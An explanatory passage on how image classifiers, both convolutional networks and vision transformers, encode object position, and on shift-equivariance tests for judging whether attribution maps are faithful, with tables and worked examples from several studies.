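Even if position can be read from a network's features, it may not affect the network's answer. Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether it does, using images of a red block and a green block on a black background. The class depended on which block was further left, but in the training images one class was always near the top and the other near the bottom. One test set kept these positions and the other swapped them.

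| Treatment of the edges | Same positions as in training | Positions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With ordinary zero padding, the network relied on height and got most of the swapped images wrong. Networks that treated all positions alike had the same accuracy on both test sets. Circular padding did worse than wider padding because it adds content from the other side of the image. (If blocks near opposite edges become neighbours, for example, their order from left to right is no longer clear.)

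A convolutional network can therefore use the location cue in LIN, but an attribution map can't easily show this. The cue depends partly on the padding, which is outside the image and so has no pixels to highlight. In the row of five pixels, the filter's output for a bright pixel at the left end is zero everywhere. The network could still classify the image as "left" by default, and a correct map of contributions to that classification would be blank.

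Keeping the position constant can make a network depend on it even when the position is unrelated to the class. The BlockMNIST-Top networks, for example, failed on digits in the lower slot. Varying the position in training can therefore help prevent this dependence as well as remove a location cue.

### Position in vision transformers

Vision transformers don't depend on padding for position. Self-attention, the step that compares an image's patches with one another, does not use their order, so shuffling the patches would, with self-attention alone, only shuffle the results in the same way. *Active Spatial Guidance* (2026) explains that these networks therefore usually receive an explicit position signal. The standard one is a position embedding, a learned code for each place in the grid, which the network adds to the patch at that place. Rotary encodings instead rotate the values used to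 compare two patches, by angles that depend on the patches' positions.

The signal is available in every such network, but the amount that remains varies. *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict each patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates from a weighted sum of its final features. It used microscope images of uniform materials, which have no natural top or centre. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average position.

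| Network | Trained on | Position signal | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | Rotary | 0.97 |
| DINOv2, small | Images without labels | Embedding | 0.86 |
| SAM | Outlines of objects, after training without labels | Embedding | 0.77 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | Embedding | 0.12 |
| EVA02 | With supervision | Rotary | 0.09 |
| Standard vision transformer | ImageNet labels | Embedding | 0.07 |

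Rotary encodings appear at both ends of the table, so the kind of signal doesn't determine the result. Training without labels seems to preserve more position information, but Pawlowsky and colleagues don't yet know why. The standard transformer could use position information in earlier layers and discard it before the last one, so its low value doesn't prove that it doesn't use position.

Pawlowsky and colleagues also trained a single attention layer to produce coordinates from a fixed grid of random values. The layer succeeded with position embeddings and with rotary encodings, but failed with ALiBi, which only gives distant patches less weight, and when it had no position signal. When they retrained DINOv2 with ALiBi, $R^2$ fell from 0.86 to about zero.

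To measure how much a transformer uses its embeddings, Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, treated them as an additional input and calculated Shapley values. To simulate the removal of the embeddings, they shuffled them among the patches. With $\phi_P$ for the value of the embeddings and $\phi_I$ for that of the image, their measure is

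$$\text{Position-SHAP} = \frac{\phi_P}{\phi_P + \phi_I}$$

As written, this is a share only if both values have the same sign. With $\phi_P = -1$ and $\phi_I = 3$, it equals −0.5.

In experiments, transformers used position when it helped. They did better without position embeddings on satellite images, where a river or road can lie anywhere. Removing the embeddings considerably lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers, where the task is to read the middle digit and ignore its neighbours.

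Bruintjes and van Gemert also made a dataset that combines both placements. They shrank photographs from CIFAR-10 to a quarter of their area and put each one in a corner of an empty frame. Photographs of some classes always appear in the same corner, and the rest appear in a random one. Position-SHAP was significantly higher for the classes with a fixed corner. They didn't use the dataset to grade attribution maps, but it would suit that purpose because element size, background and network are the same for both placements. The subjects of the photographs would still differ between placements, so one would have to swap the fixed and random classes and repeat the test.

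### Moving the element and checking the map

If a network gives the same answer wherever an element lies, a faithful map should move with the element. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turned this idea into a score. The tester shifts an image, computes a new map and compares it with the original map shifted by the same amount. With $e(x)$ for the map of image $x$ and $T_g$ for one of a set $\mathcal{G}$ of shifts, the score is

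$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \cos\big(e(T_g x),\; T_g\, e(x)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if two maps have the same pattern and 0 if non-negative maps don't overlap. Suppose the map of a row of five pixels is (0, 3, 4, 0, 0). If the tester moves the element two places to the right, the map should become (0, 0, 0, 3, 4). If the method returns (0, 3, 0, 0, 4) instead, the cosine is 16/25 = 0.64. If it returns the old map, the cosine is 0.

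The score compares a method's maps only with each other, so the tester doesn't need a ground-truth mask and can use ordinary photographs. But the position has to vary, because with one fixed position the only possible shift is zero, and any method without random steps scores 1. With the two slots of BlockMNIST, a map that always highlights the upper slot scores 1 for the original image and 0 after the swap, or 0.5 on average. With all 64 cyclic shifts of an 8×8 image, in which pixels that leave on one side return on the other, a map that always highlights the same 3×3 block scores 0.14.

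For the input gradient, a perfect score follows from the mathematics. Suppose $f(Tx) = f(x)$ for every possible image. Differentiating both sides gives

$$T^\top \nabla f(Tx) = \nabla f(x)$$

A cyclic shift only rearranges pixels, so $T^\top$ is the shift back and $\nabla f(Tx) = T\,\nabla f(x)$, which means the gradient shifts with the image. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove similar results for methods that compare the image with a baseline, provided that shifting the baseline leaves it unchanged. This is true of a plain black baseline but not of a random one.

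One test used 500 images of clothing with 100 cyclic shifts and a convolutional network whose output doesn't change under those shifts. Gradient SHAP, which uses random baselines, did not produce consistent maps across the shifts. In one example, the network assigned "T-shirt" exactly the same probability before and after the shift, but the map changed.

### What a map that moves can still get wrong

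A high score doesn't mean that the map is right. A uniform map scores 1 because shifting it changes nothing. An edge filter never uses the network, but it also scores well because edges move with the image. The test also fails to detect feature leakage. In Shah and colleagues' row of ten numbers, cyclically shifting the five possible signal positions changes neither the output nor the gradient. The score is therefore 1, although a mask would show that only a fifth of the gradient lies on the signal.

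A low score is easier to misread, because the mathematical guarantee holds only if the network treats all shifted images alike, not just the ones in the test. Suppose a network recognises a T by its stem when the T is on the left of the image and by its bar when it is on the right, but gives a complete T the same score in both places. A correct map should highlight the stem on the left and the bar on the right, and the test would wrongly count this as a failure. Showing the network a stem alone in each place would reveal that it treats the two positions differently.

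This matters for ordinary networks, whose outputs usually depend on position. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained networks that were almost unaffected by shifts, one of them on randomly shifted images, and found that attribution maps became much less consistent. They warn that a method that passes on a perfectly shift-invariant network may fail on a nearly invariant one. However, some of the inconsistency may be correct if the networks compute the same answer differently at different positions.

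On simple synthetic images, the tester can redraw the element in a new place and leave everything else unchanged. On a uniform background, this is the same as shifting the whole image, as long as nothing crosses the edge. On a photograph or in noise, the element gets new surroundings, so even a correct map may change. The original test avoids this by shifting the background too, but cyclic shifts can split an object at the edge.

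For transformers, the size of the shift also matters. Shifting by half a patch changes the content of every patch, while shifting by a whole patch only moves the patches. *HiLRP* (2026), which proposes a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, therefore shifts images by whole windows, the groups of patches that its test network, Swin-T, processes together. The network's output changed slightly, by 0.07. The rank correlation between shifted and recomputed maps was about 0.90 for HiLRP and 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. *HiLRP* concludes that its maps follow the network rather than the image. The correlation alone can't show this, because an edge filter would also score highly. The maps also became less consistent as the network's output changed more, which is better evidence because it wouldn't be expected of an edge filter.

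Other researchers now build the same property into methods and networks. *DAVE* (2026) keeps the part of a transformer's map that moves consistently under small changes, such as rotations, and suppresses the rest. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains the network so that its attribution follows the object. For both, a good score on the shift test comes partly from the design, and testers need a mask to check whether the map is on the right object.
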